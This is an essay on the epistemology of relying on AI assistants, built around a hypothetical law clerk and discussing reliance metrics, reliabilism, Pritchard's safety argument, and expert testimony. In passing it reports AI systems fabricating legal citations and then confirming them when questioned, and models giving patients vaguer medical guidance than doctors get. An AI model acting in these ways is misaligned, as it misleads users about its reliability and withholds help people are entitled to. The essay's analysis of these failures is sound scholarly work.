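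### Comparison with a rational decision-maker

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictions. Suppose a clerk switches to an AI assistant's answer in 25 of the 26 cases where switching helps and in all 6 where it hurts. She has accepted six wrong answers and rejected one right one, so by the usual count her main fault is over-reliance. But she gets 89 questions right, and would have got 90 right if she had relied on the assistant every time.

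They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI. They compare it with the level of a rational decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers, and always chooses the answer more likely to be right or, more generally, the one with the better expected payoff. Someone over-relies if her level is higher than that and under-relies if it is lower. This definition applies to a whole run of answers, so accepting one wrong answer is not enough to show over-reliance. If the clerk in the example could not tell which answers were wrong, the rational policy was to accept them all, and she relied slightly too little.

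Guo and colleagues then divide the gap between a person's score and the rational decision-maker's into two parts. They first calculate the best score anyone could get at her reliance level, by following the AI in the cases where it has the greatest advantage. The gap between the rational score and this one is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The remaining gap, down to her actual score, is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

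Suppose the clerk and the original assistant give the same wrong answer to the four questions that neither gets right, so they disagree on 32. A rational decision-maker who could always tell which of them was right would follow the assistant on 26 of those 32 and get 96 questions right. The table compares three clerks with this decision-maker.

| | Disagreements in which she follows the assistant | Right answers | Best score at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
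|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepts everything** | 32 | 90 | 90 | 6 | 0 |
| **Selective clerk** | 21 | 89 | 91 | 5 | 2 |
| **Follows it as often as she should, but in some of the wrong cases** | 26 | 88 | 96 | 0 | 8 |

The selective clerk loses more by following the assistant too rarely than by following it in the wrong cases. The third clerk neither over-relies nor under-relies, although she accepts four wrong answers and has the lowest score of the three. The clerk who accepts everything has no discrimination loss, but only because she never chooses which answers to accept. Nothing she does shows that she can tell right answers from wrong ones, so discrimination loss measures the damage done rather than ability.

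To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest possible gain from combining the two sources over using the better one alone. Here that gain is 96 − 90 = 6, so the selective clerk's losses become 0.83 and 0.33. They add up to more than 1 because she does worse than the assistant.

Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had made participants rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants followed it somewhat too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following it in the wrong cases. If so, telling those participants to be more careful in general would have addressed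 the smaller problem. In other experiments, better judgement about when to follow the AI could hardly have helped. In one by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people were hardly better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews while the AI was right 87 per cent of the time, and even a rational decision-maker would have gained little by consulting the people's answers.

The size of the losses depends on how much the rational decision-maker can tell from the case in front of her. Realistically, she won't always know who is right. If she could tell only whether a question concerned settled law or a recent ruling, her best score would be 92, and the selective clerk would fall short by 3 answers instead of 7. Guo and colleagues face the same difficulty with real data, because every review or test question is different and nobody can observe how often the AI is right on that particular one. Their main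 analysis treats each outcome as predictable, which sets the standard too high. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases and used a lower standard.

The rational decision-maker also knows from the start how often each source tends to be right. The first-day clerk who accepts an answer on settled law because it sounds learned doesn't know this. Her decision is excellent if judged by the true frequencies, since the assistant gets 97.5 per cent of such questions right and she gets 70 per cent. To judge it by what she knows, we would first have to decide what she ought to expect of an unfamiliar assistant. Someone who prefers the true frequencies can call her reliance warranted, but only because of the assistant's record, which she need not know anything about.

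## Warrant as the reliability or safety of the source

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain why the process is reliable. On this view, the first-day clerk who accepts an answer on settled law because it sounds learned can be justified in believing it, even though the clerk doesn't know the source is excellent.

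### Reliable processes

Alvin Goldman set out the reliability view in 1979. As Durán and Formanek (2018) explain in *Grounds for Trust*, he counts a process as reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs, so a single success is weak evidence of reliability. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but if a good cup comes from a reliable machine, tomorrow's will probably be good too, and the customer doesn't have to know how the machine works.

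Whether the clerk's belief is justified depends on how broadly we describe the process that produced it, a question Stefan Buijsman raises about machine learning in general. If the process is accepting this assistant's answers about settled law, it yields true beliefs 97.5 per cent of the time, and her belief is justified on her first day. But if it is accepting whatever sounds knowledgeable, it is probably much less reliable, because she would accept a bad assistant's answers too.

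### Computation that nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek developed a version of reliabilism for computer simulations. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements relevant to justifying its result, and essentially opaque if human beings could never know them all. Large simulations are essentially opaque because they go through more steps than anyone could inspect. If researchers had to check every step, they could never be justified in believing the results.

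Durán and Formanek drop that requirement. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence that it does:

- **Verification and validation:** Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
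- **Robustness analysis:** Researchers build several different models of the same thing and look for results that all of them share.
- **A history of successes and failures:** Modelling techniques have a record from earlier projects.
- **Expert knowledge:** Specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within the range they would expect.

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger evidence than expert opinion, which can be idiosyncratic. To illustrate robustness, they describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other regional populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the share of the population falling ill was 5 to 10 per cent larger in the regional model. Their agreement is a reason to believe the predicted timing, which is unlikely to result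 from a quirk of either model.

Durán has since extended the view to algorithms in general, and *From understanding to justifying* applies it to AI that evaluates forensic evidence. That paper accepts occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. For the clerk's assistant, validation is the easiest of the four to apply, since someone can compare its answers with the law reports. Verification is less useful, because a language model can run exactly as its programmers intended and still invent a case. Agreement between several language models is also weaker evidence if they were trained on much the same texts, since they may share the same mistakes.

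Ordinary reliabilists do not require anyone to show that a reliable process is reliable. Durán and Formanek let a researcher believe a simulation's results without justifying each step, but they require reasons from her if she claims that a particular way of verifying simulations is reliable. Otherwise a bad test could lend credibility to a bad simulation. They accept that this produces a chain of processes that must each be reliable, and that they cannot say where it ends. In a law firm, the partner who bought the assistant because of a test report might have to defend the test, but the clerk who uses the assistant would not.

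*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* sets a stricter standard for people who act on a result. When an error could have serious moral or legal consequences, they must properly assess whether the system is trustworthy instead of simply assuming that it is right.

### The user's assessment as the process

In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Ferrario (2024) holds that this assessment is what must be reliable. He works with credences, which are beliefs held with a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. The belief here is that an AI system is trustworthy, meaning roughly that it still meets the standards its designers set.

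Suppose a developer installs copies of a legal assistant in many firms. After a year of changes in the law, each copy has an 80 per cent chance of still meeting the standard. A clerk who is 80 per cent confident that her firm's copy meets the standard has what Ferrario, following W. H. Tang, calls a vindicated credence, because it equals the objective probability. (This is different from expecting 80 per cent of the system's answers to be right.) But her credence would also be vindicated if she had picked 0.8 at random. Ferrario therefore says that a credence is justified only if a reliable assessment process caused it, and that a process is reliable if it tends to produce credences close to the objective probabilities.

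One way he scores a credence is

score = 1 − |c − r|

where c is the user's credence and r is the objective probability that the system is trustworthy. A clerk who is always 0.9 confident scores 1 while r is 0.9, but only 0.4 if r falls to 0.3. A colleague who reads new test reports and lowers her credence to 0.4 scores 0.9. The average score over many users and occasions shows how reliable their way of assessing the system is. Ferrario recognises that users cannot run the tests that developers run. They have to make do with certification labels, other users' assessments and whatever they can check for themselves.

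If only the assistant has to be reliable, the first-day clerk's belief in its answer is justified. On Ferrario's account, however, her confidence in the assistant is unjustified, because its learned tone would have impressed her just as much if it had been inaccurate. But Ferrario measures reliability over the users of one system during a given period. If the system stayed good throughout, clerks who judged it by its tone could count as perfectly reliable. To treat their confidence as unjustified, he would have to consider how their method would have performed if the system had been worse. Jacovi and colleagues' causal condition on trust requires a similar comparison.

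On both versions of reliabilism, a user who has no doubts can be fully warranted. Durán and Formanek count her as warranted if the system behind her belief is reliable, and Ferrario does if she became confident through a reliable assessment. She does not need to have wondered whether the answer was right, and a colleague who worries about the same answer but uses it on the same basis is no better justified. Having no doubts does not require certainty either, since she may be 97 per cent confident and still not treat the question as open.

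### Pritchard's argument from safety

Pritchard accepts that generative AI is reliable, in the sense that its answers are usually right. He thinks it is still wrong to rely on it alone. This argument is separate from his claim that AI has no beliefs, and it has four steps:

1. It is appropriate to rely on something only if the outcome we want from it is safe, meaning that it could not easily fail to occur.
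2. A source can be right 99 per cent of the time and still be unsafe.
3. Generative AI is unsafe, because it sometimes fabricates answers and could easily do so even when it is in fact right.
4. So it is inappropriate to rely on generative AI alone. And since knowledge also requires safety, nobody can gain knowledge just by trusting it.

He introduces safety with the example of a thrill-seeker hanging off the side of a penthouse. She may not fall, but she easily could, just by losing her grip. If she were watching television indoors, she could not easily fall to her death.

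For the second step, he imagines a parachute that opens on 99 per cent of jumps but has a design flaw that makes it come close to failing every time. He thinks nobody should trust it. A car that barely starts each morning is similar. It may have started every day so far, but it could easily have failed to.

Pritchard argues that knowledge requires safety by comparing two people who believe that a lottery ticket has lost. One has only thought about the long odds, and the other has read the result in a respected newspaper. The first person is almost certain to be right but, according to Pritchard, doesn't know that the ticket lost, because it would have won if a few balls had fallen slightly differently. The second person does know, because respected newspapers take great care to print the right numbers. Pritchard asks anyone unconvinced to imagine that a friend has torn up their ticket after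 considering only the odds.

Pritchard also notes that when a user points out a fabricated answer, such as a citation of a source that does not exist, the AI usually retracts it at once. He thinks a confused informant would not give way so readily, and a liar would be more likely to insist. He takes this to show what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". The system usually gives true answers because it has learned to imitate experts, but nothing in it is concerned with truth, so it can easily give false ones too.

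Pritchard accepts that people can still gain knowledge when they use generative AI, provided they are alert to fabrication and check what they read, because their beliefs then no longer rest on the AI's word alone. The clerk who looks up the ruling meets this condition. It is less clear whether a clerk gains knowledge if she checked many answers on settled law last year and accepts today's without checking it. If her record shows only that 97.5 per cent of such answers are right, today's answer is very likely to be right, but in the lottery case good odds were not enough for knowledge. If the record also shows where errors tend to occur, she may have grounds for thinking that today's answer could not easily be wrong.

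### How easy is "easily"?

Pritchard gives no scale for how easily something could go wrong. His examples suggest that it depends on how small a change it would take, such as a loosened grip or the bounce of a ball.

A researcher could test an AI assistant for something like this by asking it the same question 1,000 times in slightly different words. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so even identical questions can produce different answers. Suppose the assistant answered a question about an old doctrine correctly every time, but one about last month's ruling only 600 times. Even if the clerk got correct answers to both, the answer about the ruling could easily have been wrong, while the answer about the doctrine looks much more secure.

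On this measure, safety varies with the kind of question, but Pritchard's conclusion covers generative AI as a whole. He could reply that the clerk's only basis for both beliefs is that the AI said so, and that this basis often leads to false beliefs. But that reply brings back the problem of how broadly to describe a process, because someone could just as well describe her basis as what the AI says about old doctrines.

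Repeating a question would not detect every danger, because the assistant might make the same mistake 1,000 times. A researcher would also have to look at similar questions. If the assistant's two errors on settled law both concern statutes since amended, its answers about unamended ones may be safe. If the two errors have nothing in common, any of the other answers might just as easily have been wrong.

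Rathkopf (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*. He calls a hallucination corrosive if it would mislead people about something that matters and there is no known way to tell when such errors are more likely. If researchers know where a system tends to fail, they can correct for the failures or avoid using it there. This test is more practical than asking how little would have to be different for the output to be wrong, but its result depends on what people have learned about the system. An error can therefore stop being corrosive without the system changing.

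The appeal to indifference does not settle how easily generative AI goes wrong either. Pritchard himself expresses reservations about the word in *AI and Bullshit* (2026). He says that bullshitters are indifferent to the truth because they care more about something else, such as impressing people, whereas AI has no motives at all. But a thermometer has no motives either, and a good one could not easily be wrong. A source can therefore be safe without caring about the truth, provided that its construction keeps its output in line with the facts. Researchers have to study an AI system's errors to find out whether its construction does this.

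### Newspapers and human experts

Pritchard's lottery example does not quite isolate safety, because a belief based on the newspaper is more reliable than one based on the odds, as well as safer. Suppose a ticket has one chance in ten million of winning and a newspaper misprints the winning numbers once in every 10,000 draws. A reader who concludes from the newspaper that her ticket lost is wrong only if she won and the newspaper also misprinted the numbers. The chance of both is about one in 100 billion, compared with one in ten million if she relies on the odds alone.

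The example supports Pritchard better if the reader uses the newspaper to find out which numbers came up. She will be wrong once in 10,000 draws, which is 1,000 times as often as someone who infers from the odds that his ticket lost. Yet it seems natural to say that she knows the numbers and that he does not know his ticket lost, so knowledge seems to require more than a high probability of being right.

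It is less clear that the newspaper reader's belief is safe while that of the person relying on the odds is not. A mistyped digit and a tired proofreader could cause a misprint, and that is not obviously a bigger change than a lottery ball bouncing differently. Another explanation is that the newspaper's report depends on the draw. If other numbers had come up, the newspaper would have printed those, but the odds would have been the same.

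On that explanation, some AI answers are more like the newspaper. If the courts had settled an old doctrine differently, the texts the assistant learned from would have been different, and its answer probably would have been too. An invented case has no such connection to the courts. Pritchard objects that AI learns about the world only from people's responses to it, but the newspaper's reader also learns the result of the draw from someone else's report.

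Human experts are a harder test for Pritchard's view. He accepts that they get confused and sometimes deceive people, but thinks their mistakes are of a different kind because a mistaken expert is at least trying to be accurate. Suppose a barrister answers the clerk's 80 questions on settled law from memory and also gets two wrong, despite trying to be accurate. She might easily have made another error if two cases had similar names or she had been tired. If that makes her an unsafe source, her clients cannot learn the law by taking her word for it, and few people would accept that conclusion.

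Trying to be accurate could still help in another way, because the barrister may say when she is unsure of an answer, and her clients then know what to check. An assistant that writes everything in the same confident tone doesn't give its users this help, but developers could try to build one that does.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, suggests that requiring full transparency from AI before accepting its outputs may be too demanding. Even science done entirely by people involves some uncertainty, because drawing general conclusions from evidence always carries a risk of error. A safety condition could likewise be too demanding if human experts often fail to meet it.

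### Two parachutes with the same failure rate

Pritchard's parachute seems untrustworthy partly because a 1 per cent chance of death is very high. To see whether fragility itself matters, we have to compare his parachute with a sturdier one that fails just as often.

Suppose each of two parachutes has a 1 per cent chance of failing on the next jump. The first has a weak part and comes close to failing on every jump. The second comes from a factory where one parachute in 100 has a hidden defect and never opens, while the other 99 always open with strength to spare. Someone jumping once has no reason to prefer the second, and most people would refuse both. If the weak part failed only once in a million jumps, a sensible person would choose that parachute over a sturdy one that failed once in a thousand. When the failure rates are known, they seem to matter more than how close each parachute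 comes to failing.

Two points still support Pritchard's intuition. First, the parachutes differ greatly over many jumps. The fragile one has about a 37 per cent chance of opening 100 times in a row, while the other has a 99 per cent chance, because if it opens once it will keep opening. Second, one successful test of the other parachute shows the jumper that it is a good one. An assistant's systematic errors are easier to deal with than random ones for the same reason.

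People rarely know the true failure rate. A parachute that fails on 3 per cent of jumps still has about a 5 per cent chance of opening 100 times in a row. A jumper who notices that her parachute barely opened each time has learned something that the record of successes does not show, because a near failure may become a failure in wet weather or after some wear. Tests of an AI assistant have the same limitation, because they cover only certain questions in certain words. An answer that changes when someone rewords the question slightly suggests that the assistant may do worse in use than it did in the tests.

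Pritchard also describes an alarm clock that works 99 per cent of the time but otherwise fails for no apparent reason, and says that nobody should rely on it before an important interview. Nothing in the example suggests that the clock nearly fails on the other mornings. The 1 per cent chance of missing the interview and the interview's importance are enough to explain the advice. Someone who only wants to be up in time for a radio programme could reasonably rely on the same clock.

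The first step of Pritchard's argument is therefore too strong. A passenger in a burning plane should jump even if the only parachute is the fragile one. Pritchard could still call the parachute untrustworthy, but then it can be appropriate to rely on something untrustworthy. The clerk who has to give a colleague an immediate answer about a ruling faces a milder version of this choice. Pritchard may still be right that the clerk doesn't know whether the assistant's answer is correct.

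### Adding a second check

Pritchard points out that parachutes routinely come with a reserve, even when the main one is reliable, so that the jumper could not easily be left without a working parachute. By the same reasoning, an AI system could be safe even if the language model inside it is not, as long as something else catches the model's errors.

A reserve parachute helps more if it and the main parachute fail for different reasons. If each fails on 1 per cent of jumps and the failures are independent, both will fail on one jump in 10,000. If the same careless person packed both, they could fail together on nearly 1 per cent of jumps.

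Suppose the developer adds a program that searches a database of judgments for every case the assistant cites and blocks the answer if any are missing. This would stop nearly all invented cases from reaching the clerk, however often the model invented them, but it would not detect when the answer misdescribes a real case. A second language model could compare the answer with the judgment, but it might misread the judgment in the same way as the first. That risk is greater when a model checks its own answer.

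Rathkopf argues that scientists already use screening of this sort successfully. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, can produce a plausible structure for a stretch of molecule that has none. Its developers trained it to avoid physically impossible arrangements, such as atoms too close together. The system also gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, and later experiments have tended to confirm the high-scoring parts. Low-scoring parts appear as loose, noodle-like strands, so scientists can see that they should not infer much from them. Rathkopf reaches a similar conclusion about GenCast, which forecasts the weather.

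These cases show that a generative model can be part of a dependable system even if it sometimes hallucinates, but they are weaker evidence about chatbots. Rathkopf notes that AlphaFold 3 learned from curated data, while language models learn from huge, poorly organised collections of text. Legal answers also have no equivalent of the physical limits on how atoms fit together, so a program cannot rule out a wrong reading of a judgment in the same way.

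Pritchard could accept all this. He leaves open the possibility that developers may yet make AI a safe source, and he could say that a clerk who uses the assistant with the database check is relying on more than generative AI. In that case, his conclusion applies to a model answering on its own, but not necessarily to a product that contains one.

The safety condition also does not depend on who does the checking. If the built-in checks were good enough, a clerk who had never heard of invented citations would meet it as well as one who looked up every case herself. Pritchard advises users to be alert, but a clerk who worries about fabrication and then copies the answer without checking it has not made her belief safer.

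## Whether the user must hold the grounds for relying

Reliabilists can count the first-day clerk's belief as justified even though she would have believed a bad assistant just as readily. But if a partner at her firm asked why she believed what she had written, she could only say that it sounded learned. Internalists conclude that she needs grounds of her own.

She could have two kinds of grounds. If she had read the judgment, she would have grounds for the claim itself. If she had checked several of the assistant's answers, or read the results of a good test of the assistant, she would have grounds for relying on it as a source. Hardly anyone thinks a person needs the first kind for everything she believes. The harder questions are whether she needs the second kind, and whether someone else can hold those grounds for her.

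### Why a good source may not be enough

A person who has grounds for relying on an assistant can use them to tell where to stop. A clerk who knows that the assistant does well on old doctrines because hundreds of textbooks discuss them has a reason to be careful about a ruling that no textbook has covered, which a clerk who merely finds its answers convincing lacks. A reliabilist can reply that this makes grounds useful for the second clerk's next question but doesn't show that her current belief is unjustified. That reply is fair for a single belief but weaker for someone who routinely accepts a whole class of answers, because she needs grounds to tell which answers belong to the class.

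Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, is concerned with what happens when many people stop asking for grounds. Hila argues that language models reliably pass on information whose basis other people have already established. But Hila also warns, without measuring the effect, that if users accept the correct results and stop trying to understand them, their beliefs will become less well justified and they will become less able to do their jobs and act as citizens. People do not have to understand everything, on this view, but Hila asks anyone who lacks the basis for a claim to evaluate the reliability of its source instead.

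Edward Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) suggests that being recognisable is part of being a good source. Craig considers someone who needs information and has to decide whom to ask. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) summarises his account as requiring a good informant to be competent and to show some sign that the inquirer can use to judge whether to rely on her. Suppose one person on a crowded platform knows that the train now leaves from somewhere else. A stranger gains nothing from her knowledge without some way to pick her out, such as a railway uniform.

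The stranger must be able to use the sign but need not explain why it works, so Craig's requirement seems weaker than internalism's. Chatbots still have trouble meeting it. Fluent legal prose used to be a fair sign of legal knowledge, because people took years to learn to write it and usually learned some law on the way. A language model can write the same prose about an invented case. By Craig's standard, an assistant that is excellent on settled law may still be a poor informant for a clerk who cannot tell which of her questions concern settled law.

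*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware"), a 2023 paper, argues that users of AI should be vigilant. It accepts Nguyen's view that people can trust AI by ceasing to question it, but holds that nobody should trust an AI system blindly, however well designed it is, because any judgement that it is trustworthy may be wrong. Vigilance here means being disposed to start questioning the system when signs of malfunction or unreliability appear. It does not include looking for such signs, which the paper considers incompatible with trust. A vigilant clerk can therefore copy out answers without questioning them, as long as a citation to the wrong court would stop her.

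Vigilance is an attractive requirement because it takes the clerk almost no effort until a sign of error appears. But it can protect her only from errors that come with such a sign. If 3 of the assistant's 10 wrong answers contained something odd, a perfectly vigilant clerk who accepted the rest would still pass on 7 errors. She also needs enough knowledge to recognise what is odd. Someone who doesn't know which court hears tax appeals will not notice that the assistant has named the wrong one. Anyone who argues for requiring vigilance therefore also has a reason to support making errors easier to see.

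### What the system might have to provide

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, computer scientists at Oxford, put much of that burden on the system. They ask whether a particular user, in her actual situation, has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output, check it, challenge it or leave it alone. They take accuracy for granted and add three conditions:

- **Epistemic humility:** The system shows the user the limits of its competence at the moment she is deciding whether to rely on it, and tells her what to do about them. It keeps doing so when she asks follow-up questions. A general disclaimer is not enough.
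- **Epistemic access:** The user can find out what evidence supports a claim and how strongly, see why the system selected that evidence, and challenge the answer if something is wrong.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice:** The system does not discount people's knowledge, or their need for guidance, because of who they are.

The first condition comes from the idea that a competent source knows the limits of its competence. The other two come from the idea that a trustworthy source responds to the people who depend on it. Karnatak and colleagues ask only whether an AI system's outputs work as if the system had these qualities, without assuming that it knows or believes anything. They consider each condition necessary, so a system that falls below the required level on one cannot make up for it by doing very well on another. For this reason, they warn against judging systems by a single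 combined score.

Karnatak and colleagues apply the first condition to *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. After others questioned whether the cases existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT and got the answer that they were real. In 2023 a court in New York sanctioned both lawyers and their firm. Karnatak and colleagues find two failures of humility. ChatGPT first presented the cases without indicating that they were unverified, and then confirmed them when asked. A test that covered only first answers would have missed the second failure. Karnatak and colleagues do not excuse the lawyers, who had a duty to check.

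The lawyer who went back to ChatGPT had begun to treat the matter as open, or at least wanted confirmation. The second answer gave the lawyer no new grounds for relying on ChatGPT, because it came from the same source whose reliability was in question.

Linking answers to sources would have exposed the invented cases, but it does not guarantee that the user has access to the grounds for relying on an answer. Karnatak and colleagues cite an evaluation by Varun Magesh and others of three legal research tools that attach sources to their answers. The tools gave hallucinated responses to between 17 and 33 per cent of the queries, and some of these responses cited a real case that did not support the claim. The tools may have improved since, but a clerk still has to read the judgment to detect a misused case, whereas she can dismiss an invented one as soon as she fails to find it. She must also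 decide whether the passage states the ruling or only a remark in passing, and check whether it is still good law.

### What acceptance scores leave out

Karnatak and colleagues also object to judging reliance only by whether users accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A user who accepts a right answer gets the same score whether she accepts it because she has examined the evidence or because the design of the screen encourages her to accept whatever appears on it.

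Suppose two clerks both switch to the assistant's answer in 20 of the 26 cases where switching helps, and keep their own answer in 5 of the 6 where switching would hurt. One has read the passages behind the assistant's answers. The other follows a green badge that the developer puts on longer answers, which happen to be right more often in this batch. Karnatak and colleagues would call the first clerk's deference informed and the second's misinformed. (They call deference uninformed when a person accepts an answer because doing so is easiest.) They consider misinformed deference especially damaging because a careful user may study the badge closely and be misled by it. Asking her to slow down would only make her study it more closely.

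The objection works against a single score, but not against behavioural evidence in general. A researcher could give both clerks a second batch in which the longer answers are wrong more often. The clerk who reads the passages should do about as well as before, while the other should do much worse. Jacovi and colleagues' test, which changes a model's trustworthiness to see whether trust changes too, is similar. With enough variation in the tests, a researcher can learn a good deal about people's grounds from their behaviour.

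The three researchers acknowledge that declining to answer can make users doubt a system's quality. They describe AVA-AI, which Karnatak helped to study and which answers policy questions from a fixed collection of documents. When the collection held about 50 reports, the system declined to answer between 40 and 70 per cent of the time, and users took the refusals as a sign that it wasn't much good. After the collection grew to over 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined less than 10 per cent of the time, and users could read a refusal as a judgement about the evidence. The comparison was not controlled, so users may simply have been more forgiving of a system that usually answered them.

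A more basic difficulty is that a user can get her grounds for relying on a system from somewhere else. Suppose the clerk's assistant sounds equally confident about everything and links to no sources, but she has checked a hundred of its answers and knows it is least reliable on recent rulings. She seems warranted in relying on it for settled law, even though the assistant itself has neither humility nor access. Karnatak and colleagues say that evaluators must assess each condition across the whole deployment, so they could count the clerk's records, or her firm's training, as part of it. In that case, the first two conditions describe what a user needs, and the system is only one possible source of it.

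### Whether the third condition concerns warrant or fairness

The third condition is the hardest to connect with warrant. Karnatak and colleagues illustrate it with IatroBench, a medical benchmark that David Gringras designed to test whether AI models cause harm by withholding help. In 22 clinical scenarios, the same case appeared either as a patient's question or as a doctor's consultation. The five models in this comparison gave more complete guidance when the question seemed to come from a doctor. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem received a general suggestion to seek professional help.

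The way the patient is treated looks unfair, and it also affects her warrant. If she assumes that the referral is the best advice the system could give, she is wrong, and she can't learn this from the reply. But the first two conditions already explain what is missing. The reply includes no notice that the system has withheld anything and no explanation of how she could challenge the refusal. Karnatak and colleagues discuss these omissions under humility and access.

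The psychiatrist is a better test. Suppose the answer she gets from the system is accurate and complete, states its limits and links to sound evidence. The system's treatment of patients is a good reason to criticise it, but gives her no reason to doubt that advice. Karnatak and colleagues write that reliance can be unwarranted "for particular users", so they might agree that hers is warranted. If so, it is unclear what the third condition adds in her case.

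Their other example concerns people who may never rely on the system. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that match résumés to job descriptions, changing only the names on the résumés. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85.1 per cent of the racial comparisons. A recruiter who learns this has reason to distrust the ranking, because it responds to names, which have nothing to do with qualifications. Her problem is one of accuracy, which the account takes for granted, but the bias is also an injustice to the candidate whose résumé she never sees.

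The best argument for treating the third condition as part of warrant is that accuracy tests can share a system's blind spots. Suppose an assistant learned housing law mainly from landlords' publications, and the people who wrote the test took their answers from the same publications. The assistant could easily pass while leaving out defences that tenants' advisers use every week. Asking whose knowledge is missing could then reveal errors that the test could not detect. But if discrimination leaves a user's own answer accurate, complete and open to inspection, it seems better to say that the system is unfair and ought to change, but that her reliance on this answer is still warranted.

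### Depending on experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) begins with things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that such a belief can still be rational if the believer has good reasons to think someone else has good reasons for it.

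Hardwig's layman may be unable to carry out the inquiry himself, or to judge or even understand the expert's evidence. Hardwig gives relativity as an example, since his own struggle with calculus suggested that he might never be able to follow the evidence for it. If such beliefs were irrational, Hardwig argues, we would have to accept the absurd conclusion that people become less rational as their culture learns more, because each of them personally has the evidence for a smaller share of what it knows.

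He then argues that thinking for oneself can be the less rational choice. A patient who reads up on his symptoms and makes his own diagnosis will usually do worse than one who accepts the doctor's. The clerk is in a similar position on settled law, where the assistant is right far more often than she is. If she overruled it whenever she reached a different answer, she would usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. The argument does not apply to recent rulings if she does better on those than the assistant.

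The argument also does not justify the clerk who accepts an answer because it sounds learned. Hardwig requires the layman to have good reasons to think that the expert has done the necessary inquiry, and he distinguishes having such reasons from merely believing it. He does not require the layman to have grounds for the claim itself, only for relying on its source.

Hardwig denies that the layman's reasons are evidence for the claim, partly because the case for a claim is no stronger after a layman learns that an expert has evidence for it. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this "no-evidence thesis" but agrees that people depend on experts. The clerk's situation supports Almassi. If she thinks a time limit is equally likely to be two years or six, knows the assistant's record on settled law, and is told six, she should become much more confident in six.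 It would be strange not to call the answer evidence. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, also proposes how trust can ground justified belief and knowledge in cases like Hardwig's.

Hardwig adds that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. This applies to generative AI too. When the assistant explains an old doctrine, the chain runs back through its training texts to judges and scholars who worked on the question. If it invents a case, nobody at the end of the chain has the evidence. A working link to a judgment helps the clerk even if she has no time to study the judgment properly, because it lets her see where the chain ends.

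Anyone who checks a claim still depends on others. Hardwig can ask other doctors about his cardiologist, but he then relies on them. The clerk who looks up a ruling relies on the publisher to have printed it correctly, and on an editor or database to tell her whether a later court overruled it. A person who accepted nothing without checking the source behind it would never finish, and the checks would eventually take more effort than they were worth. Looking up a ruling in a law report is still useful because the report seldom goes wrong in the same places as a language model, even though the clerk takes both on trust.

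The clerk also differs from Hardwig's layman because she can read a judgment. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that the ideal of judging the evidence for oneself still suits experts in a field. A practical reason to apply this to lawyers is that if they all took the law from the same assistant, their agreement would give clients no more evidence than the assistant's answer alone, and few people would still be able to notice its mistakes. Each lawyer can reasonably defer on most questions, but the profession needs some of its members to read the judgments themselves.

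### How a novice can choose a source

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks Hardwig overstates how blind a layman's trust has to be. Goldman founded the modern reliability theory, but here he asks what evidence an ordinary person can get about the people she relies on. He considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. She can't use her own opinions on the subject to decide who is right, because she has none or rightly doubts them.

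Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge, hold that a person is entitled to believe what others tell her unless she has a stronger reason not to. Goldman points out that this principle can't help the novice, because it supports both experts equally and they can't both be right. The clerk would have the same problem if two assistants gave her different time limits for the same claim.

Even when there is only one speaker, what the hearer learns about him can matter more than any general entitlement to believe him. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. It seems reasonable to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. An assistant whose training ended a year ago and which cannot search for newer documents is in the speaker's position when it answers a question about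 last month's ruling. The clerk can find this out without knowing any law, but she needs to know when the training ended and whether the assistant searched.

Goldman also compares the novice with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. For an AI assistant, the equivalent evidence would be whether it had access to the relevant judgments and how it performed in tests on similar questions. A clerk on her first day can understand both of these grounds for relying on the source.

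Chatbot users lack some of the evidence that people usually have about a speaker's reliability. Goldman says that a passer-by should treat a difficult mathematical claim differently if it comes from a mathematics professor she knows than if it comes from a nine-year-old. A chatbot can be as reliable as the professor on one question and as unreliable as the child on the next, though nothing about the speaker has changed. Hardwig warns that a layman who asks the right questions will catch only the more obvious frauds. The clerk may do even worse with an assistant that can answer questions about its own competence as fluently as any others.

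### Leaving some of the grounds with others

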